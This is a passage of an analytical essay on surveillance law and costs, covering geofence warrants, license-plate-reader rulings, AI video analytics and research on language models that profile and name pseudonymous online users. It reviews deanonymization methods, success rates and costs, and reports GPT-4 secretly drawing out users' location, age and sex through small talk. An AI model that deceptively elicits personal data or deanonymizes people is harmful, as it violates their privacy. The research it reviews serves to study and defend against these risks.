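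The ruling does not make geofence warrants illegal. The Supreme Court left it to the appeals court in Richmond to decide whether this warrant had probable cause and enough detail at each step. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps failed, because the police could choose whom to examine without returning to a magistrate. The police had first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted. Data from the second step showed three of the nine going to homes, a school and a hospital, and a trip to someone's home can help identify them even with the name removed.

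Other courts had already disagreed about such warrants. The federal appeals court in New Orleans had ruled that the Constitution prohibits them altogether (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Chatrie will probably gain nothing from the decision. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the lower court will apply the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence if police reasonably relied on a warrant later found invalid.

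Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision "narrow and incremental", while Alito predicted seismic effects. The holding covers only phone location records, but the reasoning goes further, because a court that ignores the amount of information no longer needs the mosaic theory to protect a short record. The defence lawyers' association NACDL already argues that it should extend to number-plate readers. The UNC School of Government thinks it may also affect warrants that ask Google who searched for a particular phrase.

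### What had to improve besides computing

A geofence search takes little computation. Over 500 million people had turned on Location History, so at 30 records an hour each, one hour produced about 15 billion records. Checking whether a record falls inside a circle takes about ten operations. The CDC 6600 could have done the arithmetic for one hour of records in 14 hours. At 20 characters per record, the data would have filled 13,000 reels of tape, which ten drives could have read in about three days. Investigators in 1964 could have waited that long in a case that wasn't urgent, but the records didn't exist.

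Nobody in 1964 could have collected location records for 500 million people. Assigning an agent to follow each person at $50 an hour would have cost $25 billion an hour. Smartphones made collection cheap because people buy, charge and carry the sensor themselves. Computing also contributed, since a phone needs fast, efficient chips to work out its position from radio signals.

The sensors also had to become more precise. The circle around the credit union covered about 0.07 square kilometres, while the smallest area in Carpenter's records was about 0.32 square kilometres, so no computer could have used records like his to determine who was inside the circle.

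Storage was the other obstacle. One day of Location History, at 20 bytes per record, takes up about 7 terabytes. That fits on one large modern hard disk but would have filled more than 300,000 reels of 1960s tape.

Computing matters more for inference about whole populations. A program can find where one person sleeps by counting the nights their phone spends in each place. Four weeks of records is about 20,000 entries, which the CDC 6600 could have processed in a fraction of a second. For 500 million people, the same analysis takes about 10¹⁴ operations, or just over a year on the 6600. A GPU could do the arithmetic in a tenth of a second, though reading the data at three terabytes a second would take about a minute. Faster computing therefore makes practical the dragnet surveillance that the Court put off considering in *Knotts*, though it adds little to the pursuit of one suspect.

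### Does cost explain the Court's decisions?

Cost appears in the Court's reasoning in *Jones*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, but that does not prove that it decides cases. Tokson, a law professor, tested the idea on all 41 cases in which the Court had applied the *Katz* test by 2020, which contained 50 separate rulings. Four people scored each ruling from one to seven on the intimacy of what police examined, the amount of information they sought and the cost of getting it. In outline, the theory predicts a search when

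x × intimacy + y × amount − z × cost > threshold

where x, y and z are the weights of the three factors. Tokson does not claim that anyone can measure these precisely. In practice, the Court usually follows whichever way at least two of the factors point. When one factor is neutral and the other two conflict, intimacy counts most and cost comes second.

The method gave a prediction for 49 of the 50 rulings, and 46 were correct. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), officers looked into a man's greenhouse from a helicopter. The flight was expensive and revealed little, and the Court ruled that it was not a search. A pat-down of a suspect's clothes also reveals little, but it is cheap and intimate, and the Court ruled that it was a search.

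The 94% score probably overstates the theory's accuracy. The scorers read the Court's opinions, so they knew who had won when they judged how intimate or costly the surveillance was. Three of them were students whom Tokson had not told about the theory, and their scores alone matched 43 of the 50 rulings. *Chatrie* is a fairer test because it came later. The surveillance cost little, the amount of data was small, and the records could show people's movements in homes and hospitals, so two of the three factors favored calling it a search. The theory predicted the result correctly, although Kagan's opinion rejected the amount of information as a test.

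The cost of a police method does not reliably predict how the Court will rule on it. The Court has allowed cheap methods such as using drug-sniffing dogs and shining a torch into a car, and it has treated the laborious examination of an office as a search. Cost seems to matter most when police can learn a great deal about someone for very little money.

The Court has shown the same concern outside police cases. In 1989 it considered whether the government must release a compilation of records about a person on request. It found a "vast difference" between such a compilation and the same facts scattered across public files that took real effort to search. Critics of the National Data Center had made a similar argument in 1966.

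### Has technology increased privacy?

Simmons (2007) argues in *Why 2007 is Not Like 1984* that this line of thought starts from a mistake, because technology has mostly made people's lives *more* private over 150 years, and that much modern surveillance is an attempt by police to catch up.

Its main illustration is a couple who want to talk in secret. In the early 1800s, neighbours would notice if they met, and an official could open their letters. In 1950 they could telephone, but an operator or any of up to ten households sharing the line might listen in. By 2007 they could use mobile phones, anonymous email accounts and encryption. People could also shop, read and print pamphlets at home, which had once meant going out.

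Simmons divides surveillance technology into three kinds. Some devices, such as hidden microphones, reveal what police could never have learned before. Others, including location trackers, do what police could already do, but more cheaply. The rest counter new ways of hiding. Simmons puts Kyllo's case in this last group, because a century earlier he would have had to grow his plants in a field, where officers could have walked in and looked. On this account, the thermal imager only restored the balance that the heat lamps had upset. Equilibrium adjustment would then favour the police, but the Court ruled against them.

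Simmons is persuasive about the privacy of communication but weaker on the privacy of movement. He concedes that technology makes round-the-clock tracking feasible for many more crimes. A mobile phone lets a couple talk privately, but it also leaves a record of where each of them was during the call. The gain in private communication does not cancel the loss of privacy about their movements.

A later change by Google does support Simmons. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' phones. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data, so an engineering change protected those records almost a year before the Court did. Other companies still keep such records. The UNC School of Government gives the example of Starbucks, whose apps collect precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it may keep them. Police will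 now normally need a warrant to demand those records, but *Chatrie* did not concern records that a government agency buys.

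## Camera networks watched by software

Police can trace a driver's movements without phone records. Roadside cameras photograph each passing number plate, software turns the picture into text, and an officer can later type in a plate and see where the car has been. Street cameras are much older than this system, but people had to watch the footage and didn't have time for most of it.

### Turning footage into records

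A plate reader finds the plate in a picture, separates the characters and matches each one to a letter or digit. The result is a line of text, perhaps 50 characters long, with a time and place. King (2026) writes in *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm* that the software also catalogues each car's make, model, colour and bumper stickers. An officer can therefore search for a car even if no witness remembered its plate.

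Tracking software follows things that have no plate. A neural network draws a box around every person and vehicle in a frame, which is a single picture from the video. The program then has to decide which box in the next frame contains the same object. A common test is how far the two boxes overlap:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

Suppose a pedestrian's box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and moves 20 pixels sideways between frames. The old and new boxes share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the overlap is 0.67. A box around someone across the street has an overlap of 0 with the pedestrian's old box. When the pedestrian moves from one camera's view to another's, the program has to compare clothing and build instead, using lists of numbers much like face templates. This is less reliable than reading a plate, since thousands of people may own the same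 black coat.

These programs find only the kinds of object they were trained to find. Newer models take in pictures and text together, so a user can ask a question about the footage. An officer could ask whether a white van with a ladder on its roof had stopped outside a shop since noon, even if nobody had trained a detector for such vans. The model divides each frame into patches, for example 32 rows of 32, and converts each patch into a token that it handles like a word. Small details may get lost, because a distant number plate fills only part of one patch.

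This flexibility takes a lot of arithmetic. If a model does one multiplication and one addition with each of 10 billion stored numbers for every token, a frame of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹³ operations. The CDC 6600 would have taken 77 days to process that frame, while a GPU running at 10¹⁵ operations a second takes a fiftieth of a second. A recognition network the size of ResNet-50 does about 2,500 times less work per picture, so it makes sense to run a small network all the time and use the large model only on frames in which something has changed.

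### Plate readers in San Jose

Flock Safety, based in Atlanta, is the leading American supplier of license plate readers. San Jose, California, has nearly 500 of its cameras, which scan hundreds of millions of plates a year, according to KQED's *South Bay Judge Rules San José's Flock Cameras Don't Invade Privacy*. The Institute for Justice, a law firm suing the city, says any officer with access can look up a driver's movements over the past 30 days. Police searched the database 261,711 times in about a year, or roughly 700 times a day, according to Briefly's *San Jose's license plate queries land it in court*.

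If San Jose's cameras make 300 million scans a year, writing down each plate by hand at ten seconds apiece would take 833,000 hours, or more than 400 full-time clerks. Software now does this work. At that rate the cameras produce almost ten pictures a second, and a modern GPU running a network the size of ResNet-50 could keep up using less than a thousandth of its peak speed. Older programs that matched the shapes of characters needed far fewer operations, so police did not have to wait for modern GPUs.

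Searching the records takes much less computing than making them. Thirty days of scans come to about 25 million lines, or 1.2 gigabytes. They would have filled 54 reels of 1960s tape, which ten drives could have read in 17 minutes. The 6600 could have answered all of a day's searches in a single pass of the tapes.

The cameras probably cost far more than the computing. If each costs $3,000 a year to rent and run, San Jose pays about $1.4 million a year, which is half a cent per scan and $5 per search. Bankston and Soltani estimate that following one suspect for 28 days with five cars costs $184,800. Unlike the cameras, which record the suspect's car only when it passes them, the team would see everything the suspect did.

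Flock's system also alerts police in real time when a camera detects a vehicle tied to an investigation or to stolen property, according to the Tulsa Flyer. If the software misread one plate in a hundred, San Jose would collect about 8,200 wrong records a day. Most would do no harm, because an error triggers an alert only if the wrong number is on the wanted list. If one possible number in 10,000 is on the list, that would happen about once a day. An officer can catch the error by looking at the photograph before stopping the car, which is much easier than judging whether two similar faces belong to the same person. The photograph doesn't help if the list is out of date and still includes a stolen car that the driver has already recovered.

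### Judging drivers by their routes

Plate records show where a car has been, and police may use them to infer what the driver was doing. The Associated Press found in 2025 that the US Border Patrol was using software to flag drivers whose travel patterns looked suspicious. The Institute for Justice (2026) lists this investigation among recent accounts of plate-reader abuse.

Accurate plate reading does little to help a program reliably identify drug smugglers by their routes. Suppose a program examines the routes of a million drivers, 200 of whom are carrying drugs. If it flags 90% of the smugglers and only 1% of everyone else, it flags 180 smugglers and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in 50 is correct. More cameras would record each route more completely, but someone who drives a long way to visit a sick parent for one night may still take the same roads as a smuggler.

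Some journeys are sensitive even when police interpret them correctly. Tulsa's public safety commissioner told a city councillor, Laura Bellis, that it would not be unusual for police to monitor cars at a protest where nobody had committed a crime, the Tulsa Flyer (2026) reports. Bellis also worried that the city's police might share data with the county sheriff, whose office has an agreement to help enforce immigration law.

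### The $30 billion estimate

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, a March 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel estimated what it would cost for AI to examine footage from every surveillance camera in the United States. The Pentagon had just declared the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Patel argued that some mass surveillance was already legal and that agencies had lacked only the staff to do it.

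Patel assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame, and a price of 10 cents per million tokens for an open model:

frames per year = 100 million × 31.5 million seconds / 10 = 3.15 × 10¹⁴

cost per frame = 1,000 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0001

cost per year = 3.15 × 10¹⁴ × $0.0001 = $31.5 billion

The arithmetic is right, and the price is plausible. Ten million frames a second at 2 × 10¹³ operations each require 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If Rubin chips sustained a fifth of their 16-bit peak, the job would take 250,000 of them and draw about 625 megawatts. At $93,000 each, the chips would cost $23 billion, or just under $5 billion a year over five years. A supplier could charge Patel's price and still cover the cost of its chips, but only a very large data centre could do the work.

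The estimate covers only the cost of feeding pictures into the model. Rough figures for the main costs it leaves out are easy to work out:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions | 50 tokens per frame, at four times the input price | $6 billion a year |
| Network links | $5 a month per camera | $6 billion a year |
| Storage for 30 days | 100 kilobytes per frame, disks at $30 a terabyte | $80 million, once |
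| Checking false alarms | One per 10,000 frames, one minute each, $50 an hour | $26 billion a year |

Storage would add little to the cost, but checking false alarms would cost almost as much as running the model and would take more than 260,000 full-time staff. A model that raised one false alarm per million frames would cut the cost of checking to about $260 million. Police would also need officers to respond to real alarms.

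The cost of getting access to the cameras is harder to estimate. Most of the 100 million cameras presumably belong to shops, companies and householders. Many do not send their footage anywhere an agency could collect it, and some point at a till or a warehouse shelf. To get the footage, the government would need the owners' cooperation, a legal order or a company that already held it.

One frame every ten seconds would also limit what the system could detect. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 139 metres between frames, so most cameras would miss most cars. The system might detect a person waiting on a corner, but it could not follow traffic. Patel's figure is too high in another way, because many cameras show an empty corridor for hours. If a small model passed only one frame in 20 to the large model, running the large model would cost about $1.6 billion a year.

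Local surveillance is already affordable. Under Patel's assumptions, the model would cost $315 a year per camera, or about $158,000 for a city with 500 cameras. Round-the-clock cover by guards earning $20 an hour would cost about $17,500 a year per camera, more than 50 times as much, even if each guard watched ten screens at once.

### Does the cost fall tenfold a year?

Patel added that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, the bill would be $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028, and by 2030 it might be less than the cost of remodelling the White House. The essay gives no source for the rate.

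Better chips can explain only a small part of such a fall. If price-performance doubles every two years, a tenfold gain takes

2 × log₂ 10 = 6.6 years

Hardware makes computing 1.4 times cheaper each year, so better models, better software and lower profit margins would have to supply the remaining factor of seven in Patel's tenfold rate. That rate is at the top of the five- to tenfold range that Gundlach and colleagues found. Better methods contributed a factor of about three to the declines they measured. However, their tests used text, and the price of reaching the lowest science scores fell only 1.7-fold a year. The price of describing a street scene may fall at closer to that slower rate, because cheap models can already do it.

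| Annual fall in cost | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (Patel) | $3 billion | $300 million | $3 million |
| 5 times | $6 billion | $1.2 billion | $48 million |
| 4.2 times (hardware and methods) | $7 billion | $1.7 billion | $93 million |
| 1.7 times (lowest science scores) | $18 billion | $10 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 1.4 times (hardware only) | $21 billion | $15 billion | $7.5 billion |

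A slower decline in cost would mostly delay the eventual result, not change it. If the cost fell fivefold a year, it would reach $300 million in early 2029 instead of early 2028. If it fell 1.7-fold a year, it would take until late 2034. But network links and staff do not get cheaper nearly as fast. Once the model costs a few hundred million dollars a year, links and staff would make up most of the bill, and a cheaper model would save little unless it also made fewer mistakes.

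Patel doubts that AI companies could prevent this by refusing to help, because open models good enough to take notes on a camera feed would follow within a year or so. That seems right, because the task demands little of a model. Patel was less accurate in claiming that people have no Fourth Amendment protection for data held by a third party. *Carpenter* had already made an exception for phone location records, and *Chatrie* widened it in June.

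### The police case

The City of San José's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Demurrer to Complaint* (2026) describes plate readers as a way to improve public safety. The system lets police scan for wanted plates in real time. In KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*, Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel says the cameras help solve violent crimes, locate suspects and find missing people, and that public safety "moves backwards" when a city removes them.

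The argument is most convincing for stolen cars, where the plate identifies the car police are looking for and an alert can arrive while the thief is still driving. A stored record could also help after a shooting if a witness remembers part of a plate. In both cases police start with a crime and a particular car, and they learn little about anyone else.

It is much harder to say how many crimes the cameras help solve. Lewbel's statement has no figures. The number of searches in San Jose does not measure this, because a search that led nowhere counts the same as one that led to a murderer's arrest. Even a list of solved cases in which police had used the cameras would overstate the benefit, since police would have solved some of them anyway. A fair test would compare clearance rates in similar districts with and without cameras, preferably after choosing at random which districts got them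 first.

Some cities have decided that the benefits are not worth losing control of their data. Mountain View, near San Jose, ended its contract with Flock after police found that the company had given the federal government access without the city's permission, KTVU reports. Flock says that it does not share data with federal authorities and that only a small number of communities have left.

### The Oklahoma ruling

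In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, was parked beside a highway when a Mazda with California plates passed. Alaniz looked up the plate in Flock's database and entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the reason for the search without having seen any violation, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026).

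The search returned more than 50 sightings over a month, including a short trip to the border between California and Arizona. Alaniz then stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle. Reports differ on the reason. Kyle was following another car too closely, according to *US judge rules a police Flock search was unconstitutional mass surveillance* (Constantin, 2026), or changed lanes without signaling, according to *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026). Alaniz gave her a warning, then told her that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking. She refused to let him search the car, so he held her until a police dog arrived. Officers found a large amount of methamphetamine.

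On 1 October Judge Sara Hill ruled that the Flock search and the prolonged stop were unconstitutional, although the original stop was lawful. She excluded all evidence that police gathered after the Flock search began.

Other courts had relied on *Knotts*, the 1983 beeper case, to allow such searches, reasoning that anyone can see a car on a public road. Hill answered that people can see a phone's owner in public too, and *Chatrie* had still protected the phone's records. She objected mainly that the system recorded every car that passed a camera, whether or not police suspected the driver, and kept the results for officers to consult whenever they liked. Hill called this "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice". She accepted that the cameras gave a less detailed picture than phone records but did not think that made the search lawful.

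Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Smalley that Hill had treated the plate readers as a tracking system and "not just a fancy camera that catches numbers and letters". This distinction matters for video analytics in general, the software that identifies and follows things in footage. A single camera records only what a passer-by could see, whereas a searchable network can reconstruct someone's past movements. If courts accept this reasoning, it should presumably also cover software that follows people by their clothes instead of their license plates.

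The ruling does not bind other courts, and Hill noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the federal appeals court for her region had decided the question. Constantin reports that three other federal courts in Oklahoma had reached the opposite conclusion. Flock expects an appeals court to overturn Hill's decision. The facts were also unusually favourable to Kyle, since a California plate is little evidence of a crime. A judge might allow the same search if a witness had linked the car to a robbery.

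### The San Jose and Norfolk rulings

The next day, California state judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed *SIREN v. San Jose*. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU of Northern California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), had brought the case in November 2025 for an immigrant rights network and a Muslim advocacy organisation. They argued that searching the plate database without a warrant violated the state constitution's right to privacy and its ban on unreasonable searches.

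*Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (Menconi, 2026) reports that El-Hajj followed a 2024 state appeals court decision about cameras in San Diego, which held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets. San Jose had sought dismissal by demurrer, a motion arguing that the plaintiffs would have no case even if all their allegations were true. The ruling therefore did not test how much the cameras reveal or how many crimes they help solve.

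Nishar and Crocker of EFF object that El-Hajj ignored the Supreme Court's decisions on collecting location data over time (*As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, 2026). The civil liberties groups have since appealed, according to Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026). The two October rulings do not directly contradict each other, because Hill applied the federal Constitution to one search of one driver's history, while El-Hajj applied California's constitution to a whole programme. In April, the Institute for Justice announced a separate lawsuit that challenges San Jose's cameras under the Fourth Amendment (*Three San Jose Residents File Federal Class Action Lawsuit*, 2026).

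California's plate-reader law may protect drivers less than it seemed to. In July an appeals court found that collecting plate data is not in itself a harm, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *San Diego appeals court finds that license plate data collection alone* (2026). King reports that the ACLU and EFF have asked the state's supreme court to review the case. They argue that people should not have to prove further injury, because the law exists to protect them from mass collection.

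In January, Mark Davis, a federal judge in Virginia, rejected a challenge to Norfolk's 176 Flock cameras because the network was not extensive enough, according to The Record's *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city*. The cameras had photographed one plaintiff's car 475 times in four and a half months and the other's 325 times, WHRO (2026) reports. The higher figure is about 3.5 photographs a day, compared with 101 phone records a day in *Carpenter*. Davis found too little evidence that the city could reconstruct all of anyone's movements, although its police chief had said it would be hard to drive any distance without passing a camera.

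Flock Safety (2026) called the Norfolk decision a clear and definitive win, but the decision depends on the size of the network. A city that keeps adding cameras could eventually need a warrant for searches that were lawful without one when it started, and no officer could tell which camera had made the difference. The decision came five months before *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court refused to set a minimum amount of location data. Hill's approach fits that judgment better than Davis's. The Norfolk plaintiffs have appealed, but an appeals court could still reasonably distinguish plate readers from phones, because a roadside camera cannot track a driver into a home or a clinic.

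## Language models that identify and profile people from text

Unlike license plate recognition, which works only where there is a camera, profiling people from forum posts requires no new sensors. People write and publish the posts themselves, often under invented names. Until recently, they could count on nobody having the time to read everything they had posted, but a language model can now do so for a few cents.

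*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

### Guessing age, income and home town

The team tested this ability on 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, posted from 2012 to early 2016 in forums where people were likely to mention personal details. Two researchers read all the comments and recorded what they could tell about each person's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, birthplace and current location. The researchers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from, while the models were given only the comments and their dates.

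GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer for 85.5% of 1,066 facts. It did best on sex (98%) and birthplace (93%) and worst on income (63%). Meta's Llama 2 matched 51% of the answers with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion, which takes about ten times as much arithmetic per word.

These scores measure agreement with two readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users. If the model made the same mistake as the readers, its answer counted as correct. The readers were reasonably sure of only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible facts, so the test provides little evidence about details that a careful person would miss.

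The readers needed 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour, or $4.33 per profile. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or less than 4 cents per profile. It was about 240 times as fast, partly because eight copies ran at once. A single copy would have been about 30 times as fast as one person.

Computing power was the limit here. A model with 10 billion stored numbers does about 6 × 10¹³ operations to read a profile of 3,000 tokens, the longest in the test. The CDC 6600 would have needed 231 days for that, while a GPU running at 10¹⁵ operations a second needs 0.06 seconds. Training the five small Romanian models in *Neurograf v1* took 9 × 10²¹ operations, which would have taken a 6600 about 95 million years. Faster chips were not enough on their own, because the models also had to learn from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web.

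A chatbot can also get personal information by asking questions. In 224 simulated conversations, Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 make friendly small talk while secretly trying to learn the user's location, age and sex. It guessed right 59% of the time. GPT-4 also simulated the users, so real people might reveal more or less.

### Putting a name to an account

A list of characteristics reduces the number of possible authors, but naming the author means finding one person among thousands or millions. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that this was possible with film ratings by matching anonymous Netflix customers to public profiles on IMDb, a film website. Their method compared tables of ratings and dates, so it could not be used on ordinary prose.

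*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the Netflix task. Given only two of a person's ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 53%, compared with 56% to 60% for the older method. With eight ratings, both models and the older method succeeded at least 97% of the time, so language models add little when the data are plentiful and tidy.

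They make a much bigger difference with prose. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, then removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. A model summarised what each user had revealed, searched the web for people who matched and checked the candidates against the summary. It could decline to answer if unsure. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

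The model correctly named 67% of all the targets (its recall), and 90% of the answers it gave were right (its precision). It did worse in two smaller tests on Reddit, identifying 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people from a careers forum, who mostly wrote about software work in general terms.

The team also started from the other end, with 987 LinkedIn profiles, and looked for each person's account among 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, the language models found 45% of the accounts and an adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%. The task gets harder as the number of accounts grows. At 90% precision, the results fit the line

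recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of accounts)

Each tenfold increase in the number of accounts therefore lowers recall by about nine percentage points. Extending the line gives 45% recall for a million accounts and 27% for 100 million, but the data stop at 89,000.

People who write more are much easier to identify. In another test, the team separated 9,781 Reddit users' activity in a general film forum from their activity in several specialised ones, then tried to match the two using only the films discussed. At 90% precision, the team correctly matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

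### Real targets and known answers

To test an identification method, researchers need text by people whose identities they know, and those people have usually been careless about their anonymity. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their Hacker News users were much easier to identify than most people who use pseudonyms.

Most real targets may also have no match to find. A forum user with no LinkedIn page cannot appear in a search of LinkedIn, but the software may still name someone. If p is the share of accounts that have a match,

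precision = p × right / (p × right + p × wrong + (1 − p) × false)

Here "right" is the share of matchable accounts that the software names correctly, "wrong" is the share of matchable accounts that it names incorrectly, and "false" is the share of unmatchable accounts to which it gives any name. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision.

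That figure deserves little weight. Among 100 million accounts, 10,000 would have a match, and the method would find 900 of them. To keep 90% precision, it could make only 100 false matches, or about one per million accounts. The experiment included only 5,000 accounts without a match, too few to measure such a low rate. Even if none of these produced a false match, the true rate could be as high as six in 10,000, or 60,000 false matches alongside the 900 correct ones.

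*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used fictional interviews to make up for a shortage of test cases with known answers. The researchers collected public facts about 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. A model wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model setups identified 47% to 48% of the subjects. Three models could identify 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

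The models' confidence ratings also indicated fairly well which answers were correct. For the six strongest setups, keeping only the answers that the model rated as highly confident raised precision from between 18% and 45% to between 89% and 97%. An agency running a large search could therefore discard most of the wrong answers without paying anyone to check them.

Real interviews gave a much lower rate. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had published 1,250 interviews with professionals after removing identifying details. Wen and Li found plausible matches for 43 of them, or 3.4%, but could not confirm the matches. They used a smaller model, so a stronger one might have found more. The rate may also have been lower because many ordinary employees have no web page about their work, whereas every subject of the invented interviews had one. Scientists are easier to identify because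 they describe projects they have also published. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists from the same collection and judged that they had succeeded with nine.

The largest test with confirmed answers found an even lower rate. European law requires Google to share search data with its competitors, and the European Commission has specified how Google must anonymise it. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find 98,501 named people, many of them conference speakers, in a sample of this data. Google's staff checked the suspected matches and confirmed that the team had found 0.094% of its targets, or about 93 people.

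Each confirmed match took an average of three hours of work, worth €105, which d'Entremont and colleagues consider too little to deter an attacker. The work averaged about ten seconds per target across all targets, because software did most of it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study but did not design it or choose the attack methods.

The low rate was partly due to chance, since the team could not know whether a target appeared in the data at all. The data also consisted of short search sessions, with nothing to show which ones came from the same person. A forum username links years of comments, and the film test shows how much that helps in identifying someone. Breaking up a long history may therefore protect people better than deleting names from it. It does not protect people who appear in other people's searches, and the Commission's measures do not cover them.

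### The cost of a million people

Suppose an agency wants to put names to a million anonymous accounts. Lermen and colleagues' cost per profile gives

model: 1,000,000 × $1 to $4 = $1 million to $4 million

For human analysts, a fair guide is a test for Britain's Office for National Statistics, in which researchers spent about three hours searching the web for each target. At $50 an hour, Bankston and Soltani's figure for an FBI agent,

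analysts: 1,000,000 × 3 × $50 = $150 million

Bankston and Soltani assume that each agent works 2,600 hours a year, so those three million hours would take about 1,150 people a year. The model's price has probably fallen since the experiment, because a given AI ability gets several times cheaper each year.

At the Hacker News success rate, the agency would get about 670,000 correct names and 74,000 wrong ones. It would not know which were wrong, so it would have to check all 744,000. At an hour each, the checks would cost $37 million, at least nine times as much as the model. If the agency skipped them, it would hold a file on the wrong person in one case out of ten.

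The Hacker News rate is surely too high for ordinary accounts. At the 3.4% rate Wen and Li found in real interviews, the agency would identify 34,000 people for $29 to $118 each. In the British test, researchers using only free information correctly matched 12% of their targets in one survey. At $150 per attempt, that comes to $1,250 per match. The comparison is rough because the data were different, but the model would cost less than a tenth as much per match.

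### Rewriting as a defence

The simplest defence is to delete names, places and dates before publishing a text. When Staab and colleagues did this with a commercial tool, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%. The tool worked best when people had stated a fact outright and made little difference when the clue was slang or a local custom.

Wen and Li compared several defences on 143 interviews whose subjects had already been identified by at least one model. The table shows the average share of subjects that 12 setups still identified.

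| Defence | Subjects identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Masking names and similar details | 62% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 46% |
| Deleting passages that software judged revealing | 35% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34% |
| Instructing the model to protect privacy | 22% |

Averages across models understate the danger, because an attacker can try several. After masking, at least one model still identified the subject in 85% of the interviews. False details protected subjects better than masking did, but some models dismissed the contradictions as transcript errors, and an interview full of false statements is of little use to researchers.

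The privacy instruction gave the best average result, but it is the weakest protection because an attacker can leave it out. It also changed what the models wrote more than what they found. One model never named anyone under the instruction, even though its searches had found the subject's name in 62% of cases.

Other software rewrites text to disguise its author's style. On one collection, the small model described in *I Am No One* (2026) cut a standard score for recognising authors from 66 to 26 and kept the prose fluent. However, *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) finds that an author's rewritten texts become easier to link as they accumulate. Changing style also does not help someone who keeps mentioning the same employer and rare illness, because Lermen and colleagues' method relies mainly on what people say.

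*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) proposes masking revealing passages and having a model reconstruct them in safer words, so that the text stays useful for research. This could help with interviews and medical notes that nobody has released yet, but it can't protect old forum posts that other people have already copied.

AI companies could also have their models refuse such requests. In 2023, models refused between 0% and 11% of Staab and colleagues' prompts, depending on the company. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can work, because each step of an identification looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

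### Surveillance and spying

In *AI and Spying* (2025), Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective hired for surveillance reports where someone went, whom they met and what they bought, while one hired to spy bugs the house and reports what they said. Phones and payment cards made surveillance cheap decades ago, he writes, but someone still had to listen to the recordings. Language models can summarise and sort conversations by the million, so he expects mass spying to follow mass surveillance.

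A language model can monitor conversations for far less money than human analysts can. An hour of talk is about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. At 10 cents per million tokens, the price in Patel's camera estimate, a model could read the transcript for about a tenth of a cent. Reading an hour of conversation a day from each of a million people would cost $1,200 a day, plus the cost of recording and transcribing it. Paying analysts $50 an hour to listen instead would cost $50 million a day.

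Schneier's examples of questions a government could then ask include who has discussed a topic in the past month and who is plotting a crime. A model could answer the first fairly reliably, but the second is much harder because few people plot crimes and many joke about them, quote song lyrics or write thrillers.

The two activities are also harder to separate than the detective example suggests. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) defines spying as working out what people think and intend, a definition borrowed from the researcher Zoe Hitzig. By that definition, a model that infers someone's religion from their purchases or their phone's location is spying, even if it never reads a message.

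### Purchased data and Section 702

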